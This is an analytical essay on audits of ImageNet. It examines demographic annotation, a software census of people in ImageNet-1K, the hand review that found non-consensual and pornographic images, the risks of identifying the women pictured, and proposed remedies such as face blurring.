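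A worker clicked on the face of everyone in the picture who looked like a member of the category, then recorded their apparent gender, skin colour and age. The choices for gender were male, female and unsure. For skin colour they were light, medium and dark, which the team made by merging the six groups of a dermatological scale. For age they were under 18, 18 to 40, 40 to 65, and over 65. The team considered using software to find the faces, but a detector that worked better on some groups than on others would have distorted the results.

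Here too the team used test questions to check the workers. It compared each worker's labels with the correct ones, and divided the number of labels in both sets by the number in at least one. Suppose a picture shows a black woman and a white girl. The correct labels are dark, light, female, adult and child. A worker who took the girl for an adult would give four of the five and score 0.8. The team excluded workers who averaged less than 0.5. It accepted a label once at least two workers, and at least half of those who had seen the picture, agreed on it. Two workers were enough for 70.8% of the images.

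Women appeared less often than men overall, although some categories consisted mostly of women. Sharlach adds that people over 40 were scarce in most categories. On average, workers recorded dark skin in only 6.2% of a category's images. Categories with a large share of dark-skinned people, such as "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%), followed stereotypes. The exception was "first lady" (51.9%), because Michelle Obama was First Lady for much of the time the team was collecting pictures. Workers were unsure of the gender in 58.2% of the images for "birth", which show newborn babies, and in 16.5% of those for "scuba diver", where suits and masks hide it.

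These figures are good evidence of large imbalances, but they record how people looked to the workers. The workers were also told to pick only people who looked like members of the category, so a worker with a fixed idea of a rapper might have passed over somebody who did not fit it. The figures cover only the 139 categories that had passed both filters and had enough images, so they do not show who was in the photographs under the slurs.

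### A tool for rebalancing a category

The team decided not to publish the annotations, although researchers could have used them to measure how well their programs work for different groups. A wrong label for somebody's gender, skin colour or age can distress the person in the photograph, and the team expected some errors despite its checks. It also decided against collecting more pictures of the missing groups, because the new pictures would have come from the same biased search engines.

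The team proposed a web tool that would keep the annotations hidden and return a balanced selection of images. The user would choose a category, one attribute and a target distribution, and the tool would leave out pictures of the groups that were too common. In the team's example, "programmer", men may make up about 90% of the people pictured, according to Sharlach, while about 20% of programmers in the United States are women. A user could ask for a selection with 20% women, to match the profession, or for an even split, to train a program that works equally well for both. The team did not want to choose between these aims. Yang pointed out that the right distribution of skin colours would differ between the United States and countries in Asia, and said "we leave that question to our user".

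The tool could have given away the hidden annotations. If somebody asked for a balanced set of programmers and compared it with the full category, the missing pictures would all be ones that workers had labelled as male. The team planned three safeguards:

- The tool would use only 90% of the images from the smallest group and discard the rest, so that a missing picture could belong to either group.
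- Users would have to request at least two groups, so nobody could ask for women only.
- Each requested group would need at least 10 images.

This safeguard gives deniability but hides little when a category is very lopsided. Suppose a category has 1,000 images, 900 of men and 100 of women, and a user asks for an even split. The tool keeps 90 images of each and leaves out the other 820. Of these, 810 show men, so a missing picture still has about a 99% chance of carrying the label "male". The harm from revealing a label would usually be small, since anyone can look at the original picture, but it would fall on the people whom the workers had mislabelled, the group the team was trying to protect.

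In the example, balancing also cuts the number of images from 1,000 to 180. The tool would balance only one attribute at a time, because balancing gender and skin colour together would leave too few pictures. Yang and colleagues estimated that it could offer an even balance of gender in 131 categories, of skin colour in 117, and of the three adult age groups in 81. They also acknowledged that users could not measure a program's error rate for each group, since that requires the annotations themselves.

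The team does not appear to have released the tool. Sharlach reported in February 2020 that the team was still working on it. ImageNet did not mention the tool when it announced the filtered dataset in March 2021, and Yang and colleagues offer only the paper on the study's project page.

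## The audit's census: who appears in ImageNet-1K, and beside what

The ImageNet team's review left out nearly everyone in ImageNet-1K, because they appear in categories for other things, such as dogs, trumpets and swimsuits. In what they call a census, Prabhu and Birhane used software to try to count these people and estimate their age and gender. The census covered all 1,000 categories and recorded about 60 figures for each, including an average NSFW score (a program's estimate of how sexual a picture is). Prabhu and Birhane published the figures and the code so that others could repeat the work.

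### Two programs and a forerunner

The census used neural networks that others had already trained. One set came from InsightFace, an open-source toolkit for analysing faces. Its detector, RetinaFace, draws a box around each face, and the toolkit then estimates the person's age and gender, coded as 0 for female and 1 for male. The other model, DEX (short for "deep expectation"), estimates age by giving every possible age a probability and taking the average weighted by those probabilities.

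Prabhu and Birhane took their DEX results from an earlier audit, Dulhanty and Wong's *Auditing ImageNet* (2019). It was the first demographic study of ImageNet-1K and also covered the "person" branch of the full dataset. Dulhanty and Wong found that 41.62% of faces in ImageNet-1K looked female and only 1.71% looked older than 60. Males aged 15 to 29 were the largest group, at 27.11%. Dulhanty and Wong warned that their method was not equally fair to all groups and offered it as a starting point.

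The DEX figures in the census cover only the training images. Prabhu and Birhane ran InsightFace on both the training and validation images. Neither count includes the test images.

### What the formulas measure

The census defines three quantities for each category *c*, which has N_c images. In their formulas, φ_i is 1 if the program found a face in image *i* and 0 otherwise, and a_i and g_i are the person's estimated age and gender. μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the gender estimates in the category.

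- Mean person count: η_c = (1/N_c) Σ φ_i
- Mean age: α_c = (1/N_c) Σ φ_i a_i
- Gender skewness: ξ_c = (1/N_c) Σ φ_i ((g_i − μ_c)/σ_c)³

As printed, none of them quite gives the quantity it is named for. Suppose a category has 1,000 images and 200 of them show one person each: 160 men aged 35 and 40 women aged 25.

| Quantity | Value from the printed formula | Value the name promises |
|---|---|---|
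| Mean person count | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean age | 6.6 | 33 |
| Gender skewness | −0.3 | −1.5 |

The person count is correct here only because each picture shows one person. Since φ_i is never more than 1, a team photograph adds as much to the count as a portrait, so the formula gives the share of images with a face. The age formula divides by all 1,000 images, so the 800 without a face lower the average as if each showed somebody aged 0. The same division makes the skewness five times too small. The formulas also allow only one age and one gender per image, with no rule for pictures of several people.

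Skewness is an awkward measure of gender balance even when calculated correctly, and the share of women would have been easier to read. Skewness describes how lopsided a distribution is. Because men have the value 1, a mostly male category gets a negative score and a mostly female one gets a positive score. As a category approaches 100% men or women, the score grows in magnitude without limit, and at 100% it is undefined because the standard deviation is zero.

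The mistake is probably in the printed formulas, not in the calculations behind the results. Prabhu and Birhane report a mean age of 24.89 for the bikini category. According to a later count, about 59% of the pictures in ImageNet-1K's clothing categories contain a face. If the same share holds for the bikini category, and the census had divided the sum of the ages by all the category's images, the people in it would actually average about 42 years old. That is hard to believe, so the census most likely averaged over only the images with faces, as it should have.

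### How many people there are

InsightFace found 101,070 people in 83,436 images, and the DEX results include 132,201 people in the training images alone. Prabhu and Birhane use these figures to derive a "prevalence rate" of 7.6% to 10.3%, which they round to 8–10% of the dataset in the main text. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), repeats both rates.

This figure is the number of people divided by the number of images, so a photograph of ten people counts ten times. The share of images with at least one person is a different figure, 6.3% by InsightFace's count.

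The audit's undercount of faces is a bigger problem than the wording. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) used software to detect faces and had paid workers correct the results. They found far more faces than the audit did.

| | InsightFace | DEX | Human-checked count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 1,331,167 | 1,281,167 | 1,431,093 |
| Images with a face | 83,436 (6.3%) | – | 243,198 (17%) |
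| Faces | 101,070 | 132,201 | 562,626 |
| Faces per 100 images | 7.6 | 10.3 | 39.3 |

The human-checked count includes the test pictures, but their inclusion cannot explain the gap. Even if all 100,000 test pictures contained a face, nearly 11% of the remaining pictures would still have one. The human-checked count is also fairly accurate. Two graduate students checked 1,000 validation pictures from 20 categories that they expected to be difficult, and found an average of 1.25 false positives and 0.95 missed faces per 50 pictures.

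InsightFace found an average of 1.2 faces in each image that had any, compared with 2.3 in the human-checked count, so it probably missed many people in groups and crowds. Prabhu and Birhane trusted the DEX total less because that model more often detected people who were not there. Even if it did, its higher total was closer to the human-checked count.

Even the human-checked count misses some people, because it covers only faces. It leaves out anyone photographed from behind, or from the neck down to show off a garment. An undercount doesn't weaken the audit's argument about consent, since it means that more people than counted are in the dataset without having agreed to it.

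The human-checked count also best shows where people appear. The share of images with a face ranges from 97.5% for bridegroom to 0.1% for the rock beauty, a saltwater fish. In 106 categories, more than half of the images contain a face. Some of these are obvious, such as volleyball and military uniform, both over 90%. Across broader groups of categories, the share is 59% for clothing, 48% for musical instruments, 35% for wheeled vehicles, and under 2% for birds and insects.

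### Men, women and age

InsightFace classed 73,746 people as men, with an average age of 33, and 26,840 as women, with an average age of 26. This leaves 484 people without a gender label. Oddly, 440 of them are in the small validation set, and Prabhu and Birhane do not explain why.

Women make up about 27% of the people in ImageNet-1K on these figures. Prabhu and Birhane describe the imbalance as "much akin" to what Dulhanty and Wong had found, but Dulhanty and Wong's audit put the share of women at 42%. If the 42% applies to the 132,201 people in the DEX results, DEX found about 55,000 women and 77,000 men in the training pictures, while InsightFace found 26,195 women and 71,439 men. The counts of men would then be close, but DEX's count of women would be about twice InsightFace's.

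Possible reasons are that InsightFace missed women's faces or classified women as men, or that DEX classified pictures of men or of no one as pictures of women. Prabhu and Birhane caution that such programs can be highly error-prone for some ethnic groups, and cite work by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in which gender classifiers made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Human labels for a sample of the faces would have helped to resolve this. Without them, the safest conclusion is that men outnumber women by an unknown margin.

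Prabhu and Birhane also checked how well the two programs agreed across categories. They used the correlation coefficient *r*, which is 1 when two sets of figures rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Quantity | Correlation between DEX and InsightFace |
|---|---|
| Person count | 0.97 |
| Gender skewness | 0.72 |
| Mean age | 0.57 |

The first figure is a correlation, which shows only that both programs found more faces in the same categories. It doesn't help to establish the rate of 7.6% to 10.3%, although they argue that it does, because two programs can agree and both be wrong. The human-checked count later showed that both were far too low.

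The weak agreement on age and gender is more informative. A correlation of 0.57 means that one program's mean ages account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. Prabhu and Birhane conclude that programs that do well on familiar test pictures become unreliable on new ones. Their conclusion is plausible, but chance may explain part of the disagreement. In 784 of the 1,000 categories, at most a quarter of the images contain a face, and an average over a few people can change a lot if one program misses two of them.

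The figure for age also suggests that the printed formula is wrong. If the census had divided by all images, a category's "mean age" would mostly have reflected how many of its pictures had faces. The programs' counts of those pictures agreed almost perfectly, so their mean ages should have agreed nearly as well, but they did not.

The results are more dependable where the differences are large. In the five clothing categories where the audit found voyeuristic photographs, the average gender estimate was between 0.16 and 0.19, meaning the program classified more than four fifths of the people in them as female. Their average ages were between 25 and 30. Women are a minority in ImageNet-1K by either program's count, but a large majority in its swimwear and underwear categories. Prabhu and Birhane chose these categories, which also had high NSFW scores, for closer inspection.

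### Dog breeds and musical instruments

Prabhu and Birhane then looked for subtler patterns in pictures where the person is only background. They checked whether men and women appeared beside the things stereotypes associate with them.

Prabhu and Birhane sorted 120 dog breed categories into the American Kennel Club's seven groups (toy, hound, sporting, terrier, non-sporting, working and herding), with an extra group for breeds not on the club's list, and compared the groups' average gender estimates from DEX. By these estimates, people pictured with non-sporting, working and herding dogs were more often male, which Prabhu and Birhane connect to studies of which dogs their owners see as manly.

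This result is weak. The non-sporting group is mixed and includes the poodle, which few people would call a masculine dog. The sporting group, which includes the retrievers and pointers that hunters use, is not among the three.

The program may also have mistaken some of the dogs for people, so some of the men counted beside the working dogs could be dogs. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Amazon's face detector falsely reported 57 human faces in 250 pictures of five dog breeds, including 20 on the Bernese mountain dog and 11 on the rottweiler, both working breeds, but only 4 on the silky terrier. The DEX figures came from a different detector, but Prabhu and Birhane report many false detections in those results too. A program that mistakes a dog for a person then estimates its gender, and might well class a big, heavy-headed dog as a man.

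The result for musical instruments is much stronger. Earlier research on schoolchildren's stereotypes had classed the cello, oboe, flute and violin as feminine, and the drum, banjo, trombone, trumpet and saxophone as masculine. Among the 17 instrument categories in the census, the harp, cello, oboe, flute and violin leaned most towards women, and the five instruments classed as masculine leaned most towards men. A random ranking would match the stereotypes this closely less than once in half a million tries. Prabhu and Birhane may have had some freedom in choosing the instruments, since Yang and colleagues count 26 instrument categories, but that could hardly produce the whole pattern. Instruments also have no faces that a program could confuse with a player's.

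It is less clear that the pattern is a fault of the dataset. If most harpists are women, an accurate sample of harpists will be mostly women. Prabhu and Birhane accept that the stereotypes partly reflect real norms, and suggest that the search engines' Western slant carried those norms into ImageNet. Showing that ImageNet exaggerates them would require figures for who plays each instrument, which the census does not include.

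An accurate pattern can still cause errors if a model learns to use the player as a clue to the instrument. Prabhu and Birhane cite a 2018 study by Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cisse, in which a model trained on ImageNet treated pictures with black people as typical of the basketball category. Prabhu and Birhane did not test whether the same happens with women and flutes.

Later research on another dataset suggests that such pairings carry over into models. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures and counted how often each gender appeared alongside particular caption words. A linear formula based on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model trained on the collection: CLIP, which matches pictures to text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures.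 ImageNet-1K has single labels instead of captions, so the percentage may not apply to it, but a model trained on it can pick up the same kind of association.

### Categories with children

The audit lists 30 categories in which Prabhu and Birhane found pictures of infants and children, "and possibly more". Some are for baby products, and a very high proportion of the pictures in four of these (bassinet, cradle, crib and bib) show infants. Children are less expected in others, such as screwdriver, computer keyboard, punching bag and plastic bag. The list also includes one-piece swimsuits, one of the five clothing categories with high NSFW scores.

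The list shows that children are spread across the dataset, so removing a few obvious categories would not remove them all. It does not give the number of children, and a category may have been listed because of a single picture.

Prabhu and Birhane think that these pictures may have legal consequences under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. They point to three passages:

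- Article 8 sets conditions for a child's consent to online services.
- Recital 38 explains that children deserve special protection because they may be less aware of the risks.
- Article 14 lists what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data from somebody else.

Article 8 fits the case poorly because it concerns services offered directly to a child, and nobody offered these children a service. Article 14 is closer, since the ImageNet team got the pictures from search engines and not from the people shown. However, it has an exception when informing everybody would take disproportionate effort, particularly in scientific research. Prabhu and Birhane do not claim that anyone broke the law, and they recommend working with lawyers on the question.

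Parents may have posted some of these photographs for relatives to see, and an infant in a crib could not have consented to the posting or to being included in the dataset.

### Whether people in the pictures affect accuracy

Prabhu and Birhane aimed one part of the census, which they call "devil's advocacy", at researchers who care mainly about how well their programs perform. They divided the number of people in each category's training pictures by the number in its validation pictures, and ranked all 1,000 categories by this ratio. Then they ran two standard networks, ResNet50 and NasNet, and compared the results for the 25 top-ranked categories with those for the rest.

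Both networks had significantly lower top-5 accuracy on those 25 categories (*t* between −3.06 and −3.87). This may be because a network trained on many images of an object with a person learns to rely on the person, and then does worse when the object appears alone.

The test cannot show this, though. A category has up to 1,300 training pictures but only 50 validation pictures, so the ratio depends heavily on whether the program happened to find one, two or three people among the 50. The 25 categories may also be hard to classify for another reason, such as containing small objects that people hold. A better test would compare a network's accuracy on pictures with and without people inside the same category. Prabhu and Birhane present the result as material for further study, not as the main reason to change how researchers build datasets.

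### The objection to classifying gender at all

Scholars who read a draft of the audit objected to its use of gender classifiers. These programs sort people into two groups by appearance, which excludes non-binary people and can misgender transgender people. Prabhu and Birhane criticize such systems on the same grounds elsewhere in the paper. They also endorse Crawford and Paglen's argument against inferring a person's character or identity from a photograph.

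In reply, they mostly concede the point, acknowledging a "moral paradox" in using the models. They agree with *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a report on gender and race in AI, that classifying gender by appearance is scientifically flawed, and add that it carries a high risk of abuse. They treat the disagreement between DEX and InsightFace as further evidence against the technology, and invite others to repeat the census with better and more responsible tools.

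This is candid, but it weakens the census. If the classifications have no scientific validity, neither do the findings about men and women that rest on them. Prabhu and Birhane could have made the narrower defence that the census estimates how people look and uses the estimates only to describe large groups. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021) takes this position about another set of pictures. Its annotators recorded "perceived gender presentation" and could answer "unknown". They had no "non-binary" option because nobody can see another person's gender identity in a photograph. The paper recommends using such labels in aggregate, to find out whether a program works less well for some people than for others.

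That defence would justify asking the question, but not the census's method of answering it. InsightFace assigned nearly everyone to one of two groups, including people a human annotator might have marked as unknown.

Girrbach and colleagues took more care in their own software census. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size software's gender labels no longer reliably matched people's. They also trained their classifier to label a box "unclear" when there was too little to go on, and "mixed" when it contained people of different genders. Two people then labelled 648 pictures as a check. The classifier never confused men with women there, but it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden and the annotators had chosen "unclear". Prabhu and Birhane show examples of mistakes they noticed in the ImageNet census but report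 no such comparison, so they could not say how often its gender labels were wrong.

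## The hand review: how the voyeuristic and pornographic images were found

The census estimated who appears in ImageNet-1K, but it could not show whether a photographer had taken a picture covertly. For that, Prabhu and Birhane needed people to look at the pictures. The training and validation sets hold more than 1.3 million pictures, and even at two a second, the speed Li had assumed when planning ImageNet, each reviewer would have needed about 185 hours. Prabhu and Birhane instead used software to pick out about 7,000, which take about an hour at that speed, and had five volunteers sort them. All five volunteers agreed on 61 pictures.

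### Four kinds of image

In October 2019, about a month after ImageNet Roulette closed, the technology news site The Register published a report by Katyanna Quach on what ImageNet contained. The headline listed "naked kids, drunken frat parties, porno stars, and more". Prabhu and Birhane credit the report with revealing misogynistic pictures of four kinds, and they used these as the classes for their own search:

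- beach voyeurism, meaning covert photographs of people sunbathing or swimming
- upskirt photographs, taken up a woman's skirt
- exposed private parts
- "verifiably pornographic" pictures

In her 2021 thesis, Birhane calls the press evidence "anecdotal". A few examples prove that such pictures exist, but nobody can remove or study the rest without knowing which ones they are, so Prabhu and Birhane wanted a list. They chose these four classes partly because criminologists and feminist scholars had already studied them and laws in several countries deal with them. They cite, for example, an article on the Voyeurism (Offences) Act 2019, which made upskirting a specific offence in England and Wales.

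The volunteers looked for known kinds of image, which made the task manageable but left them without a class for anything else. In a passage on AI-generated art, Prabhu and Birhane write that the bikini and brassiere categories also include underage nudity. This would be the most serious finding in the audit, but the hand review had no class for it and they give no count, so their results can't be used to check the claim.

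Prabhu and Birhane explain the word "verifiably" in a note on another dataset, Google's Open Images. They call photographs of children in it "verifiably non-consensual" because they had checked with the person who uploaded the pictures to Flickr. They describe no such check with an outside source for the pornographic pictures in ImageNet, where the evidence is that five people looked at the pictures and agreed.

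In the abstract of the published version, Birhane and Prabhu put a colon after "verifiably pornographic" and list the other three classes, as if these were all kinds of pornography. In the results, "verifiably pornographic" is a separate class containing only a handful of the 61 pictures.

### How the NSFW score works

To find likely pictures, Prabhu and Birhane used a free model by the developers Gant Laborde and Bedapudi Praneeth. GantMan (Laborde's username), in *NSFW Detection Machine Learning Model*, defines its five classes:

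- "drawings": harmless drawings, including anime
- "hentai": pornographic drawings
- "neutral": harmless pictures of other kinds
- "porn": pornographic images and sexual acts
- "sexy": sexually explicit images that are not pornography

The model gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for each of five classes, and the five scores add up to 1. Prabhu and Birhane defined a picture's NSFW score as the sum of its scores for "hentai", "porn" and "sexy".

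| Output | Woman in a bikini | Sexual act |
|---|---|---|
| drawings | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| hentai | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| neutral | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| porn | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| sexy | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| **NSFW score** | **0.03 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.73** | **0.01 + 0.70 + 0.02 = 0.73** |

The two pictures get the same NSFW score, although the model's separate outputs for them differ clearly. Adding the outputs makes sense for a first search because the model often splits its score between classes. In a sample output from GantMan, a picture gets 0.52 for "sexy" and 0.44 for "porn". Neither number is decisive alone, but the NSFW score is 0.98. The drawback is that a high score may mean pornography or just swimwear.

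The "sexy" class probably covers a lot of swimwear. Synced (2019) reported on a collection of over 220,000 pictures with the same five classes, which the data scientist Alexander Kim had gathered to automate some of the work of human moderators. Its examples for "sexy" are nude photos, Playboy, bikinis and beach volleyball. Kim, writing as alex000kim, warns in *NSFW Data Scraper* that the data are noisy. If Laborde and Praneeth trained their model on this collection or a similar one, it learned to give ordinary holiday photographs a high score.

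GantMan reports an accuracy of 93% for a version built on the Inception V3 network. Prabhu and Birhane used a version built on MobileNet v2, a smaller network designed for phones, so we can't infer the accuracy of their scores from that figure.

### From 1,000 categories to five

Prabhu and Birhane averaged the NSFW scores in each of the 1,000 categories and plotted the averages against the census's gender estimates. They then ran affinity propagation, an algorithm that groups nearby points around typical examples and determines the number of groups automatically. One of the five resulting groups consisted of five clothing categories that had high average scores and whose images showed mostly women. The age estimates suggested that most of these women were young.

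The table gives the averages for the five categories, and for three others that matter later.

| Category | Average NSFW score | In the high-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Bikini | 0.86 | yes |
| Maillot (a one-piece swimsuit) | 0.80 | yes |
| Maillot, tank suit | 0.77 | yes |
| Miniskirt | 0.62 | yes |
| Brassiere | 0.61 | yes |
| Shower cap | 0.13 | no |
| Kimono | 0.09 | no |
| Holster | 0.06 | no |

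Prabhu and Birhane also compared the scores with the meanings of the category names. They represented each name by 300 numbers based on the words it tends to appear near in text, reduced these to two to draw a map, and plotted each category's average NSFW score as height. The map had sharp peaks around brassiere, bikini and maillot. Somebody looking for covert photographs of women could have picked out the same categories by reading the list of names, but the software also checked the other 995 categories for any that scored as high on average.

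A category has at most 1,350 training and validation pictures, so the five clothing categories hold at most 6,750. The shortlist of 7,000 pictures must therefore have consisted mainly of these five categories in full. It must also have included pictures from other categories, because the final list has one each from shower cap, kimono and holster. Prabhu and Birhane do not explain how the volunteers came to see these three, and their main text places all the pictures in the five clothing categories. The software may also have flagged single pictures with very high scores.

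### What the volunteers found

The volunteers were three men and two women aged 23 to 45. Prabhu and Birhane kept a picture only if all five assigned it to the same one of the four classes.

The bikini category has the most pictures on the resulting list, with 24. Prabhu and Birhane describe all 24 as beach voyeurism, but their list has 22 under that heading and two under exposed private parts. The brassiere category has two pictures of exposed private parts, one upskirt photograph and one pornographic picture. The three pictures from shower cap, kimono and holster all show exposed private parts. The rest come from the two maillot categories, where most are beach voyeurism, and from miniskirt, where most are upskirt photographs.

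In the audit, the main text and a summary card give the total as 62 pictures, but the appendix gives 61. The data file that Prabhu and Birhane published has 61 entries, and Birhane's thesis also gives 61, so 62 is probably a mistake.

### Why 61 is a minimum

The 61 pictures are about 0.9% of those the volunteers inspected, and about one in 22,000 of all the training and validation pictures. Neither figure measures how common such pictures are in ImageNet-1K. The 0.9% can't be extrapolated to the whole dataset, which would give over 11,000 pictures, because Prabhu and Birhane chose the categories where they expected to find the most. One in 22,000 is too low if there are any others outside the shortlist, where hardly anybody looked.

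The review almost certainly missed other pictures. Average scores help find categories full of sexual pictures, but they are bad at finding single pictures in harmless categories. In a category of 1,300 pictures, one picture with a score of 1 raises the average by less than 0.001. The holster category has a very low average but still contained a picture that all five volunteers put on the list. Ranking all the pictures by their individual scores and inspecting the highest in every category would have been better.

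Requiring unanimity also kept the number down. If each volunteer independently recognises a covert beach photograph four times out of five, the probability that all five recognise it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the review would miss two thirds of such photographs. If each recognises it 95% of the time, the review would still miss nearly a quarter. Real volunteers' judgements are not independent, because everyone recognises a blatant picture, so the review probably missed fewer than these figures suggest. But the volunteers also had to agree on the class, so a covert photograph of a topless sunbather would be dropped if three voted for beach voyeurism and two for exposed private parts, even though all five had objected to it.

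Prabhu and Birhane do not report how many pictures three or four volunteers agreed on, which would have shown how much the result depended on the rule. They also did not estimate how much the review missed. They could have done so by having the volunteers inspect a random sample from the other 995 categories. The sample would have needed to be large, because finding nothing in 3,000 pictures would give 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 were objectionable, which would still allow for over 1,300 in the dataset.

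The review also left out the 100,000 test pictures and the roughly 13 million pictures that are only in ImageNet-21K.

A covert photograph wrongs the woman in it, which is a reason to remove it however many others there are. The count matters to anyone who wants to use the list to clean the dataset, because deleting the 61 pictures would remove the clearest cases in five categories and leave an unknown number elsewhere.

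### Clothing, consent and the Araki photograph

The volunteers could not use the NSFW score to tell which pictures in the five categories were taken covertly. The bikini pictures had an average score of 0.86, so at least seven in ten must have scored above 0.5, but fewer than two in a hundred ended up on the list. The score roughly measures how much skin and what kind of clothing a picture shows, so a catalogue photograph of a model and a covert photograph of a stranger in the same bikini could easily get the same score. Prabhu and Birhane object to the lack of consent, which the score does not measure.

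Volunteers can sometimes infer a lack of consent. A photograph taken up a skirt is strong evidence of it, and a distant photograph of a sunbather's body with her face turned aside is weaker evidence. But a friend may have taken the sunbather's picture as a joke, and some pornography uses paid performers to imitate covert photography. Volunteers can also miss a lack of consent. If a woman posed happily for a partner who later put the picture online against her wishes, it would look consensual to all five volunteers.

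Volunteers therefore had to infer more for some classes than for others. They could see whether a picture showed exposed genitals, but often had to guess whether a sunbather knew about the camera. Beach voyeurism is the largest class on the list, so much of the audit's best-known finding depends on the least certain judgement. The unanimity rule gives some protection against mistakes, because five people are less likely than one to misread an innocent photograph in the same way, but it does not help when the picture itself is misleading.

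All five volunteers classed the picture from the kimono category as showing exposed private parts. It turned out to be a bondage photograph by Nobuyoshi Araki, a Japanese artist known for erotic work, and Prabhu and Birhane place it on the "fine line" between eroticism and pornography. A museum visitor would see it with the artist's name and perhaps some explanation, and could choose not to look, but in ImageNet it was one of about 1,300 examples of a kimono. Knowing where it came from makes covert photography very unlikely, but it doesn't make the picture suitable for a dataset of everyday objects or show that the person in it agreed to be included.

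Prabhu and Birhane kept the photograph on the list and used it to argue that context matters. They add that merely possessing a copy would be a crime in some countries, so a researcher who downloads ImageNet could break the law without knowing it. This is possible, but they name no country or statute, and the work they cite is a book about the anti-pornography movement, self-published through Lulu. Still, they sensibly recommend that whoever distributes a dataset with such pictures should warn people about them.

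The Araki case also affects how to read the total of 61. The audit's summary card counts the pictures on the list as "confirmed misogynistic images", but the volunteers confirmed only what the pictures appeared to show. Since one picture turned out to be a work of art, learning the origins of some others might change the verdict on them too. The total is a minimum for pictures that look objectionable to five people, but a slightly less secure minimum for pictures that somebody took or shared without consent.

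### Why the audit calls the images misogynistic

Prabhu and Birhane do not define "misogynistic". They write that they object to the "non-consensual aspect" of the images, not to the categories themselves or to pictures of women's underwear. They draw on research by Clare McGlynn, Erika Rackley and others, who treat covert photographs, upskirting and the sharing of private sexual pictures as parts of one continuum of image-based sexual abuse. On this view, each picture involves somebody using another person's body for sexual purposes without consent, and most of the people pictured are women.

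The word "misogynistic" fits voyeuristic and upskirt photographs well, even if nobody on the ImageNet team or among the Mechanical Turk workers felt hostility towards women, because the photographer had already wronged the women pictured and including the photographs in ImageNet continued that wrong. It fits the other two classes, nude and pornographic pictures, less well, because nudity is not misogynistic in itself and a performer may have agreed to appear in a pornographic picture. By Prabhu and Birhane's standard, such a picture is objectionable because its subject did not agree to be in ImageNet, but that is equally true of the scuba divers in the dataset.

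Prabhu and Birhane's search was also likely to find pictures of women, because they had shortlisted categories in which the census found mostly women. Reviewing ImageNet-1K's swimming trunks category in the same way would have shown whether men on beaches appear in covert photographs as often. It would be surprising if they did, given what is known about voyeurism, but Prabhu and Birhane did not make the comparison.

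### The risk that the women could be identified

ImageNet does not name the people in its pictures, but Prabhu and Birhane found that this does little to protect them. For a small fee, commercial services can automatically search the web for other photographs of the same person. Prabhu and Birhane used one to identify people in the voyeuristic and other non-consensual pictures. Most were women, and they included teachers, medical professionals and university professors.

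Prabhu and Birhane warn that people in the pictures could be blackmailed, or exposed as, for example, sex workers in a country where sex work is illegal or considered shameful. In her thesis, Birhane extends the warning beyond the 61 pictures to potentially anybody in a large image dataset, and shows blurred search results for pictures from ImageNet's people categories.

ImageNet makes these pictures easier for a blackmailer to find, although they were already on the web. It gathers more than a thousand bikini pictures in one place, in a form that suits automatic processing, and its many copies survive after a website has taken the original down. A woman who gets a covert photograph removed from the site where it first appeared has no reason to suspect that universities and companies still have it.

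Prabhu and Birhane do not say how many people they searched for or how often they succeeded, so readers cannot tell whether the women they identified were typical or unusually easy to find. They deliberately withheld these figures, along with how many such pictures there were and where to find them, because they feared the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. They did alert the curators, and emailed the curator of the dataset concerned a specific example. Withholding the figures seems right, since a success rate would have strengthened the paper but harmed the people in the pictures.

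The test was itself intrusive, however, because Prabhu and Birhane identified the women themselves to show that strangers could. They describe telling the curators about the problem but do not mention telling the women. A professor who learns that a covert photograph of her is in a famous dataset may be distressed and unable to do much about it, but if nobody tells her, she cannot ask for its removal.

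### Publishing the list

Although they withheld the details of the identifications, Prabhu and Birhane published the list of 61 pictures along with the census data, and gave the file name, category and class of each picture. They say the list allows other scholars to study the problem and researchers in countries with strict laws to deal with the pictures as they see fit. Publishing it also helps the many people and institutions that have their own copies of ImageNet-1K, which the ImageNet team cannot edit. A private message to the curators would not have reached these users, but anyone with the list can delete the pictures from their own copy.

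Anyone with a copy of the dataset can also use the same list to find its most abusive pictures, and Prabhu and Birhane explain that the women in such pictures may be identifiable. Publishing the list is hard to reconcile with the decision not to reveal where the pictures were. They could have offered it on request to people who explained why they needed it, at least until the curators had responded. That would have slowed the cleaning of copies and made the finding harder to check, but it would have kept 61 file names out of a paper that anybody can download.

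## Blurring faces and replacing images: the alternatives to removal

Prabhu and Birhane want the curators to delete the kinds of pictures on their list. But deletion only helps with pictures that somebody has found, and more than 240,000 others in ImageNet-1K show the faces of people whom nobody asked for permission. The audit therefore proposes several other measures, some of which researchers have since tried. The ImageNet team blurred the faces in ImageNet-1K, a group at the University of Oxford built a training set without people, and Sony paid people for their photographs.

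### The audit's proposals

Prabhu and Birhane warn that a quick fix could hide the problem while appearing to solve it. They suggest these partial remedies:

- **Replacement.** If a category such as "bikini" is worth keeping but some of its pictures are not, curators could substitute photographs of people who agreed and received payment. Some of the people already shown might also agree, for money, for credit or out of altruism.
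- **Blurring.** Curators could obscure faces and give researchers a way to report any that they missed. Prabhu and Birhane suggest methods such as DP-Blur, which adds random noise so that one can calculate how much privacy it gives.
- **Synthetic images.** Researchers could train programs on sketches, on computer-generated pictures, or on a few artificial examples that condense a larger dataset.
- **Ethical checks during labelling.** The screen that workers use could ask them to report abusive pictures.
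- **Review boards.** Universities have committees that approve medical and psychological research on people. Prabhu and Birhane want such boards to be mandatory for large image datasets.
- **Audit cards.** Curators would publish a summary of a dataset's purpose, how they made it and its known faults.
- **Requests to search engines.** Auditors could ask face-search services to drop identifiable people from their indexes.

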